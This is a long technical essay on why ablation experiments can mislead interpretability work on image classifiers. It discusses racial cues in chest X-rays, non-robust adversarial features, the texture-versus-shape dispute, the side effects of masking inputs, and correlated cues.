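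The frequency filters gave the strangest results. A low-pass filter keeps the coarse structure of an image and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. Networks trained on low-pass images predicted race well until the images were visibly degraded. Networks trained on high-pass images still predicted it well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. So a network doesn't need visible anatomy to predict race. But these networks were retrained on filtered images, and one trained on ordinary X-rays may not use the same fine detail.

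Retraining can matter a lot when images are blurred. Networks trained on images mildly blurred with a low-pass filter kept most of their performance. When the researchers blurred the test images for an already trained network without retraining it, its AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.72. The comparison is rough because the two blurs may have differed in strength, but the network that wasn't retrained may well have relied on fine detail that a retrained one could do without.

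In the heat-map test, the researchers used a rectangle to cover the regions that seemed to matter most to a trained network. The AUC stayed at or above 0.67. Gichoya and colleagues take this as evidence that the information is spread across the image. The result does show that the covered regions didn't hold all the information the network could use. But a fall from over 0.9 to 0.67 is large, and it could mean that those regions mattered a great deal or that the rectangle itself disrupted the network.

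After all these tests, the team could not isolate any feature of the images that explained the predictions. Their retraining experiments are well suited to testing whether a hospital could remove race from its X-rays before training a network on them. This seems very hard, because networks could still predict race from almost anything that was left. (Whether networks that diagnose disease use this information is a separate question.) The few tests on finished networks didn't identify the cue those networks used.

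### Later explanations

Some explanations concern how hospitals take the images. Banerjee and colleagues named scanner settings, equipment and technicians' preferences as possible cues, but judged that these weren't enough on their own. Gichoya and colleagues later found that models could still predict race from images taken with a single type of equipment or at a single hospital location. They also argued that in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert all patients had been imaged in the same places by the same processes, "presumably independently of race", but they didn't test this directly.

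It now looks doubtful. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, review the later work and report that Lotter (*Nature Communications*, 2024) found that technical recording parameters, such as view position, contribute strongly to the detection of race. View position is the direction from which the X-ray beam passes through the patient. If a hospital uses some directions more often for one racial group than for another, the direction helps to predict race. Holding the machine and the hospital constant doesn't remove this cue, because one machine can take several views.

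View position is an ordinary, nameable property that hospitals often record. Gichoya and colleagues listed image acquisition as a general heading, but their summary of experiments contains no test of view position. So part of the mystery seems to have come from a nameable cue that they did not test separately. It is unclear how large a part, since Sutariya and Petersen call these parameters "major contributors" without giving a figure.

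Sutariya and Petersen report that Burns and colleagues (2023) could later identify race from the greyscale histogram of a chest X-ray alone, a cue that is harder to put into everyday words. A histogram counts how many pixels have each level of brightness but not where they are, so shuffling every pixel of the X-ray would leave it unchanged. This helps to explain why the patch experiments failed to find a location, since each large patch may contain a similar mixture of greys.

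Gichoya and colleagues had come close to testing this cue. They tried to predict race from average pixel values for different tissues and got an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. But an average can hide a difference that the full histogram contains. An image that is half black and half white has the same average brightness as one that is mid-grey all over. The list included one way of summarising brightness, and its failure is little evidence against the others.

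*RadDiff* (2026) takes the acquisition argument further. Its system describes in words how two sets of radiology images differ. The researchers applied it to a network they had trained on 15,000 chest X-rays, with equal numbers from White, Asian and Black patients, and concluded that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction. "Largely" is a strong claim, because these descriptions suggest cues the network might use but don't measure how much it relies on them.

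Sutariya and Petersen tested whether simple changes to the images would weaken the racial cues. They trained networks to diagnose disease from frontal X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, then froze each network and trained a probe, a small model that predicts race from the network's internal activations. They repeated this with images cropped to a box around the lungs, with everything outside the lungs masked, and with local contrast evened out.

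| Change to the images | Race AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUC, CheXpert | Diagnosis AUC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Cropping to the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Masking all but the lungs | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Evening out local contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 |

These AUCs are far below 0.98 because the networks were trained to find disease, not race, so the two studies don't measure the same thing. Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can reduce racial information while keeping diagnosis accurate. Their results support this for CheXpert, which the networks had not seen in training, but cropping made no difference on MIMIC-CXR. Evening out the contrast, which changes the local mixture of greys, didn't lower the race AUC on either dataset. That is weak evidence against brightness as the main cue, although the networks were trained on the altered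 images and could have adapted to them.

Acquisition settings probably explain a substantial part of the effect, and brightness patterns carry some of the information. The two overlap because the way a technician takes an X-ray affects its brightness. Sutariya and Petersen still describe the racial cues as spread across the whole image. Researchers took years to get from "no identifiable feature" to this partial list, even though they knew that race could be predicted from the images and had some of the largest image collections in medicine.

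### Patterns that people do not perceive

The X-ray case leaves open whether the remaining cues are beyond human perception or just undiscovered. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed more generally that networks can classify by patterns people don't notice. They started from adversarial examples, inputs with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give the wrong answer. To a person, an adversarial picture of a dog still looks like the original, but the network may call it a cat.

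Many researchers had regarded these errors as defects in the network, caused for instance by too little training data. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the small changes often alter something that really does help to predict the class. They call such a property a "feature" and define it as a function f that gives each image a number. Take a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 for dogs and y = −1 for cats. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

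$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees when an adversary may add the worst change δ from a set Δ of permitted small changes:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

Suppose f averages +0.3 for dogs and −0.3 for cats, and a change too small to see can shift it by 1.0 in either direction (these numbers are also invented). Its usefulness is 0.3 on ordinary pictures but falls to 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7 under attack, so f then points to the wrong class. This makes f a useful, non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards a network for using f because it optimizes only for predicting the labels.

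To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the labels looked wrong. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and began with a normally trained classifier. For each picture x, they chose a target class t and searched for a nearly identical picture that the classifier would put in that class:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x' - x\| \leq \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(x', t)$$

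Here L is the classifier's loss for the answer t, and ε limits how far the new picture may differ from the old one. They then labelled the new picture t. For example, a picture that anyone would call a dog might have an invisible change and the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

They did this in two ways. In one version they picked each target at random, so that what people could see in a picture had almost nothing to do with its label. In the other they used a fixed rule, under which every dog might become a "cat" and every cat a "ship". They also repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet. These are the accuracies on the ordinary test pictures:

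| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that had learned the visible shapes would label real dogs as cats and be wrong nearly every time. An accuracy of 43.7% means that the new network often relied on patterns from the invisible changes instead, and that these patterns carried information about real dogs and cats. Ilyas and colleagues had designed each change to alter the original classifier's answer, so that classifier was sensitive to them too.

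In a second experiment, the researchers took a network trained to resist adversarial changes and built new pictures that preserved, as far as possible, only the features it used. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures also became fairly resistant. When they built the pictures using a normally trained network instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance. The classifiers' vulnerability therefore depended partly on which features their training pictures contained.

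This is a serious difficulty for an ablation study. An experimenter looking at CIFAR-10 would list ears, tails, fur and backgrounds, but could not list a faint pattern that no person sees. Covering a dog's ears also removes any such pattern in the same pixels, so the score may fall because the pattern is gone, and the experimenter will credit the ears. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on such features, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

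### Objections and the present state of the question

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments. Two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the relabelling experiments.

Goh suggested that the small changes might also carry a trace of visible features. When labels are random, no other visible feature predicts them, so the new network can learn from even a slight visible shift towards the target class. He found that this contributed a little to the result with random targets, but he found no evidence that it affected the fixed-rule result. Under the fixed rule, visible features are already strongly associated with the wrong label, and a slight shift can't reverse that. The fixed-rule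 accuracy of 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the random-target accuracy of 63.3%, which probably includes a small contribution from visible features.

Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing about real pictures. He also showed that a network can be vulnerable even when the data contain no useful non-robust features. Some adversarial examples are therefore just defects. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this and say they never meant to claim otherwise. Their argument requires only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, because those examples would remain even if the defects were fixed.

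Eric Wallace's comment describes networks trained on another network's mistakes, and on its answers to pictures from an unrelated dataset. They too did well on the real test set, so the relabelled pictures may just let the new network copy the old one. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they believe the new network does copy the old one's features, and that the copy would do badly on real pictures if those features were useless. This is a convincing argument that the features are useful, but useful features can also be visible. One of their own examples is a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs, a cue that anyone can see. Learning from labels that look wrong does not, by itself, prove that a cue is invisible. In the relabelling experiment, the evidence for invisibility is the limit ε on how much each picture could change.

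People may be able to perceive the cues in some adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to such an image, and they did better than chance on most of the images. This gives an experimenter little help in writing a list of candidate cues, because choosing from a set of labels is much easier than noticing a pattern without prompting. It does suggest that the boundary between cues people can and can't perceive is less sharp than the word "non-robust" implies.

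The relabelling result has been replicated, but researchers still disagree about what adversarial examples are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation based on superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units, so they overlap and can interfere with one another. Each account could be right about some adversarial examples, because Ilyas and colleagues don't claim to explain all of them. Any rival account would still have to explain how a network trained only on mislabelled pictures could recognise over 40% of ordinary pictures.

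## Does the edit remove only the cue it was meant to remove?

In the formula for the score change, "x without c" means an input that lacks the cue and is otherwise the same. Experimenters can rarely make such an input. Replacing snow with grass, for instance, darkens the picture too. An edit can also leave part of the cue behind, or produce a picture so unusual that the network's behaviour on it is not representative of its behaviour on ordinary pictures.

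The best-documented example is a dispute over whether image networks recognise objects by texture or by shape. Three groups tested the same type of network, ResNet-50, and each reached a different conclusion, largely because they edited the pictures differently.

### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture from photographs of objects by turning them into black silhouettes or line drawings of the edges. Networks recognised these much less often than people did. The researchers pointed out that the missing texture may not be the reason, because networks trained on photographs have never seen a line drawing and generally cope badly with unfamiliar kinds of picture.

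The researchers designed the cue-conflict images to avoid this problem. Style transfer adjusts an image until a network's activations for it match the layout of one picture and the overall statistics of another. The researchers blended 160 photographs of objects on a white background with 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles, to make 1,280 images in 16 categories. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 64%, and none of its top three classifications was a cat.

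Ten people saw the same images for a fifth of a second each and clicked on one of 16 icons. For people and networks alike, the researchers counted the answers that matched the shape and those that matched the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

The shape bias calculation excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. If a network gives the shape's class for 20 images out of 100, the texture's class for 60 and something else for the other 20, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture.

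### A longer list of cues

Burgert and colleagues have three objections to these images. The texture pictures also carry colour and pieces of shape, so a network that answers "chair" for a boat with a chair texture may be responding to bits of chair outline. The texture also covers the background, while the shape is confined to the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture receives much more for the texture's class. The icons people clicked on looked like silhouettes, which may have led them to choose by shape.

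Their own experiment, the shuffling and smoothing test from the first section, had no conflicts. They removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in the same 16 categories. They also changed the candidate list, splitting shape into global shape (the outline of the object) and local shape (the form of its parts) and adding colour. People chose from a list of words instead of icons. This is the accuracy that people and three networks retained:

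| Removed cue (and edit) | People | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (greyscale) | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| Texture (smoothing that keeps strong edges) | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Global shape (3 × 3 shuffle) | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Local shape (6 × 6 shuffle) | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape and has no inherent bias towards texture.

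The two sets of results are compatible, and part of the dispute is over what to call the cue. When "shape" and "texture" are the only categories, the blending process can put local shape in either one. For example, a texture picture made of many bottles contains many bottle necks. If ResNet-50 recognises the necks in the blended image and answers "bottle", the first study counts that as a texture answer. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that their textures could contain small shapes, and that many bottles side by side count as a texture even though one bottle doesn't.

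### How much did each edit remove?

Comparing the 80% with the 28% is fair only if both edits removed similar amounts of their cue, and by Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, they didn't. The researchers scored texture by how much fine detail and local contrast remained in a picture, and shape by how well its edges still lined up with those of the original, with 1 meaning no loss.

| Edit | Texture left | Shape left |
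|---|---|---|
| Edge-preserving smoothing | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary (Gaussian) blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Six-by-six shuffle | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The smoothing left about half of the texture, while the shuffle destroyed over four fifths of the shape. A stronger filter would remove more texture but also damage more of the shape. Burgert and colleagues accept that their edits only reduce a cue and that texture can survive the smoothing.

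The choice of pictures also favoured their conclusion. For most categories they used the photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. These probably contain several strong cues, so removing one lowers accuracy only a little. The 16 categories were also broad, and telling a dog from a truck takes less fine detail than telling two breeds of dog apart. Over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture therefore matters more than the 80% suggests, although local shape still matters more than texture in 88% of the classes.

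The smoothing was strong enough to detect reliance on texture. When the researchers used the same filter to test networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures, accuracy fell substantially on all five datasets. This makes the small loss on everyday photographs more credible.

### Does shuffling create edges of its own?

Rearranging the pieces of a photograph in a six-by-six grid adds fine detail where unrelated pieces meet. The grid has five vertical and five horizontal borders, which add up to about 2,200 pixels of border in a picture 224 pixels wide. The researchers capped the texture score at 1, so an edit that adds fine detail gets the same score as one that leaves the texture alone.

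As a control, Burgert and colleagues shuffled each picture, cut out the two-pixel-wide borders between the tiles, and pasted only these borders onto the original picture. This added a grid like the one in the shuffled picture but left the tiles in place.

| Network | Grid | Accuracy with lines only | Accuracy with tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2 × 2 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 × 4 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
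| ResNet-50 | 8 × 8 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 × 8 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

They rightly conclude that the lines alone don't explain the damage from shuffling. But with the finest grid, the lines alone reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by roughly half as much as the full shuffle did. We can't simply subtract one loss from the other, because the lines also interrupt real contours and the two effects may not be additive. The control also used grids of two, four and eight, whereas the main results came from grids of three and six. The 28% therefore probably overstates, by an unknown amount, how much ResNet-50 relies on local shape.

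The case is stronger for ConvNeXtV2, a more recent network. The lines hardly affect it, but it still loses most of its accuracy when the tiles move.

A smaller problem is that the researchers counted an answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. An odd picture can lower a network's confidence without changing its top answer. When they used the top answer instead, ResNet-50's figure for local shape rose from 28% to 36%, but the ranking of the cues stayed the same.

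### A third answer

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises both experiments, starting with leakage between the cues in the blended images. If shape were a clean cue in these images, the classes whose shapes networks recognise most easily there should also be the easiest to recognise as silhouettes and as edge drawings. The match was good only for edge drawings. The texture cue also correlated somewhat with the shape measures, which suggests that it contained some shape information.

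The shapes were also easier to recognise than the textures. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both in the blended images, the participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. In some images the shape is harder to recognise. For example, a keyboard covered in elephant skin no longer looks like a keyboard. The overall gap weakens the human half of the original comparison, because people can't choose a texture they can't identify. Their shape bias of 95.9% may partly reflect how poor the textures were. Geirhos and colleagues had already noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

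Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much a network uses either cue. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%, although the first hardly uses either cue. Shape bias can also rise because the network has become worse at recognising textures. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained to resist large adversarial changes had a shape bias of 0.74, against 0.22 for the ordinary version. But when they tested shape separately, with a score described below, the resistant network scored lower than the ordinary one (0.43 against 0.56).

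Their last complaint is that ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 classes, but the cue-conflict test considers only 16 categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit", which isn't one of the 16, and its second is "cat", the test records "cat" and counts this as recognising a cat. With all 1,000 classes, convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet-50) named the right shape for 4% of the blended images and the right texture for 21%. With the 16 categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shorter list greatly affects how often a network is recorded as recognising either cue, but it has less effect on ResNet-50's preference between them. Its shape bias was 0.22 with the 16 categories and just under 0.20 with all 1,000 classes.

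Kim and colleagues' replacement, called REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue separately. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries, and collected 300 pictures of each. For a shape image, they cut out the object, blur its interior and draw the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearrange them. They then look up the rank r of the correct class in the network's full list of 1,000 and average the reciprocals over N images:

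$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

If the correct class comes first for one image, second for another and hundredth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. ResNet-50 scored 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, so it showed almost no preference on this test.

The images are much easier to recognise than the blended ones. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, and the convolutional networks' first choice was right for 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. But the test measures whether a cue is enough on its own, which is closer to inserting a cue than to removing one. A network that can recognise a strawberry from a patch of its skin may still rely on something else in an ordinary photograph. The shape and texture scores also aren't directly comparable, because they come from different classes, such as hourglasses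 for shape and strawberries for texture. When the researchers used classes with less distinctive shapes or textures, the test no longer showed the effects they expected.

REFINED-BIAS was validated by assuming that certain training methods, such as training on pictures with misleading textures, should make a network rely more on shape, and then checking whether it and the cue-conflict test showed this. REFINED-BIAS did, while the cue-conflict test did so for only some of the methods. The assumption is reasonable, but if a training method doesn't do what its designers intended, an accurate test would fail this check.

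Burgert and colleagues' test failed it too, which is one of Kim and colleagues' criticisms of that study. They also argue that the study doesn't fully account for low-level texture cues and still depends on a ratio. The texture criticism is fair, given how much of the texture survived the smoothing. The ratio criticism is weaker. Burgert and colleagues divide by the accuracy on the original pictures and report each cue separately, so one cue's score can't rise because another's has fallen.

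The three tests measure different things. I think the cue-conflict test is decent evidence that ResNet-50 and people respond differently to the blended images, but weak evidence about what the network uses in an ordinary photograph. The shuffling experiment tests that more directly, and local shape is the best-supported answer for everyday objects, though the new edges and the leftover texture make it uncertain by how much.

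### When the input is simply odd

The grid lines are one case of a general problem. Let x̃ be the picture that the experimenter actually produces, as opposed to the ideal picture that lacks only the cue. The measured change then has two parts:

$$f(x) - f(\tilde{x}) = \big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without } c)\big] + \big[f(x \text{ without } c) - f(\tilde{x})\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the cue, and the second is the side effect of the edit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wolf's score falls from 0.90 to 0.30 when a grey block covers the snow. The experimenter sees only the total drop of 0.60, but if the ideal picture would have scored 0.70, the snow accounts for 0.20 of that drop and the grey block for 0.40.

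The side effect can be large because a masked picture is an off-distribution input. The network was never trained to ignore a grey block, so it processes the block as part of the scene. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed this effect in a ResNet-50 by dividing ImageNet pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacking out more and more of them. With part of a flatworm photograph blacked out, the network classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were missing, and these are all sensible labels for a picture covered in black squares.

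The same thing happened across 10,000 pictures. When the researchers blacked out half of each picture at random, the network's answers were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The answers changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important squares first, so the loss of useful information can't be the main reason. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new answers were mostly unrelated to the original ones. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

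The choice of fill colour also affects LIME, which works by greying out patches. The researchers ran LIME on the same ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours and compared the patches it ranked highest. The lists from two colours agreed little more than random lists would. The researchers then checked the explanations by blacking out the top-ranked patches to see how soon the network changed its answer. Random explanations did about as well as LIME's, because black squares disrupted the network wherever they were.

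### What to put in the hole

Using a colour other than black doesn't help much. Jain and colleagues also tried the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each picture and a random colour for each pixel, and got results very similar to those for black. So there is no particular reason to treat the usual grey fill as neutral.

Blurring the region reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Blur also leaves some of the cue behind. The researchers could still roughly tell what was in a picture after blurring all of it, and a network may be able to do the same. If a blurred patch of snow still looks like snow, a small change in the score isn't evidence that the network ignores snow.

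Inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with something plausible, should make the edited picture look more like a photograph. But the most plausible filling may be the cue that was removed. If the snow under a wolf is removed, the model may well fill the gap with snow again, and if a dog's snout is removed, it will probably generate another snout. The experimenter can prompt the model for grass instead, but then has to check that it hasn't also changed the wolf's paws or the light.

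Resampling fills the gap with material from other pictures and averages the output over many fillings. The result depends on which pictures supply the material. Suppose a classifier gives a wolf 0.95 on snow and 0.30 on any other ground, and that snow appears in 10% of all photographs but in 90% of wolf photographs. These are the average scores for the two obvious choices:

$$\text{ground from any photograph: } 0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.30 = 0.365$$

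$$\text{ground from wolf photographs: } 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.885$$

Drawing the new ground from any photograph changes the score by 0.585, while drawing it from wolf photographs changes it by only 0.065, for the same classifier and the same wolf. The first choice can produce unnatural scenes, such as a wolf on a kitchen floor. The second keeps the scene natural but mostly replaces snow with more snow, which hides the classifier's reliance on it. Neither choice is right in general, but the first is more useful for finding out whether the classifier will fail away from snow, provided that the seams around the new ground don't disturb the network too much.

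### Retraining, and leaving the pieces out

Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain procedure, often called ROAR, was an early answer to this problem. If a network has trained on pictures with missing pixels, such pictures are no longer unlike its training data. Jain and colleagues tried a version with squares, training a new ResNet-50 with half of the squares in each picture blacked out at random. This network kept its original answers for much longer as squares were removed, and LIME's explanations of it also did better than random ones. The drawback, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledged, is that the experiment now describes a new network.

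Geirhos and colleagues made a similar comparison in the texture dispute. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, which destroys the original textures. An ordinary ResNet-50 had the right class among its top five answers for 92.9% of normal pictures but only 16.4% of repainted ones. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures reached 79.0% on them, so they still contained most of the information needed for the task. The ordinary network may have done worse on them because it relied on texture or because it hadn't been trained on pictures with brushstrokes, and these figures don't show which.

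The researchers checked that the edit had removed the cue by using BagNets, networks that see a picture only through small windows and so can't use the overall shape of an object. A BagNet with windows of nine by nine pixels reached 70.0% accuracy on normal pictures but only 10.0% on repainted ones, even after training on repainted pictures. The repainting had therefore destroyed most of the local information. This test is more convincing than looking at the pictures.

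Jain and colleagues' own remedy, which works for vision transformers, avoids having to fill the removed region. A vision transformer cuts a picture into squares and turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that also records the square's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the experimenter can delete the tokens for the removed region. A convolutional network doesn't allow this, because it slides its filters over a complete grid.

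A small vision transformer kept its original predictions even when tokens covering large parts of the picture were deleted, and when a prediction did change, the new one was usually related to the old. Its predictions stayed spread over many classes instead of collapsing into mazes and crosswords. Blacking out squares of the picture worked less well for this transformer than deleting tokens, but still much better than it did for the ResNet-50. A transformer trained with missing squares behaved almost the same as one trained normally. Deleting tokens therefore seems to cause little disturbance of its own in this network, so the experimenter can test the original without retraining it.

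Deleting tokens can remove a cue confined to particular parts of an image, such as a hospital tag, but not a sepia tint or a texture that runs through the whole picture. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the shape of the gap can still reveal that a dog was there. The method also doesn't work on a ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network and doesn't split images into tokens.

In those cases the experimenter can at least measure the side effect with a sham edit, which disturbs the picture in the same way but leaves the cue in place. Burgert and colleagues' pasted grid lines are an imperfect example. For the wolf, the experimenter could use the same tool to replace the snow with different snow. If the score falls as far as it did with grass, the tool is probably responsible. If it stays at 0.90, the drop to 0.30 with grass probably comes from the difference between snow and grass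 rather than from the tool.

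## What if the guessed cue is correlated with the real one?

Even if an experimenter could add or remove any cue without the side effects described in the previous section, correlation between cues could still make a cue that the network ignores look important, or hide a cue that the network uses.

An invented collection of 100 wildlife photographs contains two cues, snow and pine trees. Each cue appears in 50 photographs, and 90 of the 100 photographs have both cues or neither.

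| | Pine trees | No pine trees |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 45 | 5 |
| No snow | 5 | 45 |

The network outputs 1 if there is snow and 0 if there isn't, and it ignores trees. The experimenter suspects that it uses trees, and starts by comparing its outputs on the photographs with and without trees. Of the 50 photographs with trees, 45 also have snow, so the average output is 0.9. Of the 50 without trees, five have snow, so the average is 0.1.

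$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{trees}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{no trees}] = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, that looks like strong reliance on trees. But if the experimenter edits out the trees and leaves the snow, the output doesn't change for any photograph, so the score change is 0.

The comparison can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose a network's score is a weighted sum, f = w₁ · snow + w₂ · trees, with each cue counting as 1 when present. The gap between photographs with and without trees is then w₂ + 0.8w₁. A network that uses only snow (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0) has a gap of 0.8, and so does one that uses only trees (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0.8). If w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.8, the gap is zero, even though removing the trees from a photograph changes the score by 0.8. (Units inside a network can also carry a cue in order to cancel it, which is a subject for the next section.)

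Editing gives the right answer about trees in all these cases, but it doesn't suggest snow as a candidate. Still, if the gap is 0.8 and the edit has no effect, something that usually accompanies trees must be driving the output. Because trees and snow don't always appear together, there are ten photographs in which the output doesn't match the trees, and the experimenter can try to see what those ten have in common.

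### When either cue is enough, or both are necessary

Many networks use more than one cue. The table shows the outputs of four simple networks for every combination of snow and trees, where 1 means "wolf".

| The network answers "wolf" for | Both cues | Snow only | Trees only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow or trees | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Snow and trees | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
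| Every photograph | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a photograph has both snow and trees, removing just one of them doesn't change the answer of a network that answers "wolf" when it detects snow or trees. Removing either cue alone from this photograph therefore can't distinguish that network from one that answers "wolf" for every photograph. Only removing both cues together can, because the first network's output then falls from 1 to 0.

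For the "snow and trees" network, removing either cue or both lowers the output by 1. Each cue seems to account for the whole output, and the effects of removing each one alone add up to 2, although the output can only fall by 1.

The experimenter can avoid both mistakes with a factorial design, which tests every combination of present and absent cues. With two cues there are four versions of each photograph, and their outputs give the interaction:

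$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{snow only}) - f(\text{trees only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

I is −1 for a network that computes "snow or trees" and +1 for one that computes "snow and trees". It is zero when the effects add up, as they do for a network that uses snow alone. Single ablations give only the first three terms, because the fourth requires removing both snow and trees.

Correlation affects how serious the problem is over a whole dataset. These are the average score changes over all the photographs, first if snow and trees occurred independently and then with the 90% agreement above:

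| Network | Remove snow, independent cues | Remove snow, 90% agreement | Remove both, 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow or trees | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Snow and trees | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

For the "or" network, removing snow matters only in photographs that have snow but no trees. These make up a quarter of the collection if the cues are independent, but only 5% if they usually occur together, so correlation cuts the measured reliance on snow to a fifth even though the network is the same. For the "and" network, removing snow matters wherever both cues are present, so correlation raises the measured reliance from 0.25 to 0.45.

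As described earlier, a full factorial design for k cues requires 2^k versions of every photograph. Removing at most two cues at a time requires fewer versions but can miss cues the network uses. If any one of three cues is enough for the answer "wolf", removing one or two of them from a photograph with all three doesn't change the answer.

As a compromise, an experimenter can test fewer versions by removing each cue from a photograph that has all of them and adding each cue to a photograph that has none. Including the two starting photographs, this takes 2k + 2 versions for k cues, or 42 for twenty. It identifies a network for which any one cue is enough, and one that needs every cue. But suppose the network needs snow or trees, and also fur or a muzzle. Then no single removal or addition has any effect, while removing all four cues changes the output from 1 to 0. These results show that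 the cues interact, but the experimenter has to test more combinations to find out how.

Even in the full design, a cue missing from the list can make a listed one look irrelevant. If the network outputs "wolf" whenever a photograph contains either snow or a watermark that nobody noticed, and every photograph has the watermark, removing the snow never changes the output.

### Inputs that cannot exist

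A factorial design needs photographs with snow and no trees, which are easy to imagine, but some other combinations of features are impossible. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status (this Hooker is not the one behind remove-and-retrain). Measuring the importance of pregnancy by changing it independently of sex tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

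Hooker and Mentch criticize permutation importance, a common method for data in tables. The analyst shuffles one column's values among the rows and measures how much the model's errors increase. Hooker and Mentch tested the method on simulated data in which they knew the true weight of each of ten features. They trained random forests (models that average many decision trees) and small neural networks on 2,000 examples, and repeated this 50 times. Permutation ranked the features correctly when they were all independent. They then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9, and permutation ranked both above three others with the same true weight, and often above a fourth with a larger weight.

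A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on the first of two features, but the second was strongly correlated with it, so the training examples lay close to a diagonal line. The forest's predictions varied almost entirely with the first feature near that line, but they also varied with the second feature far from it, where there were hardly any training examples. Shuffling moves many test points into those sparse regions, so the irrelevant feature seems to matter.

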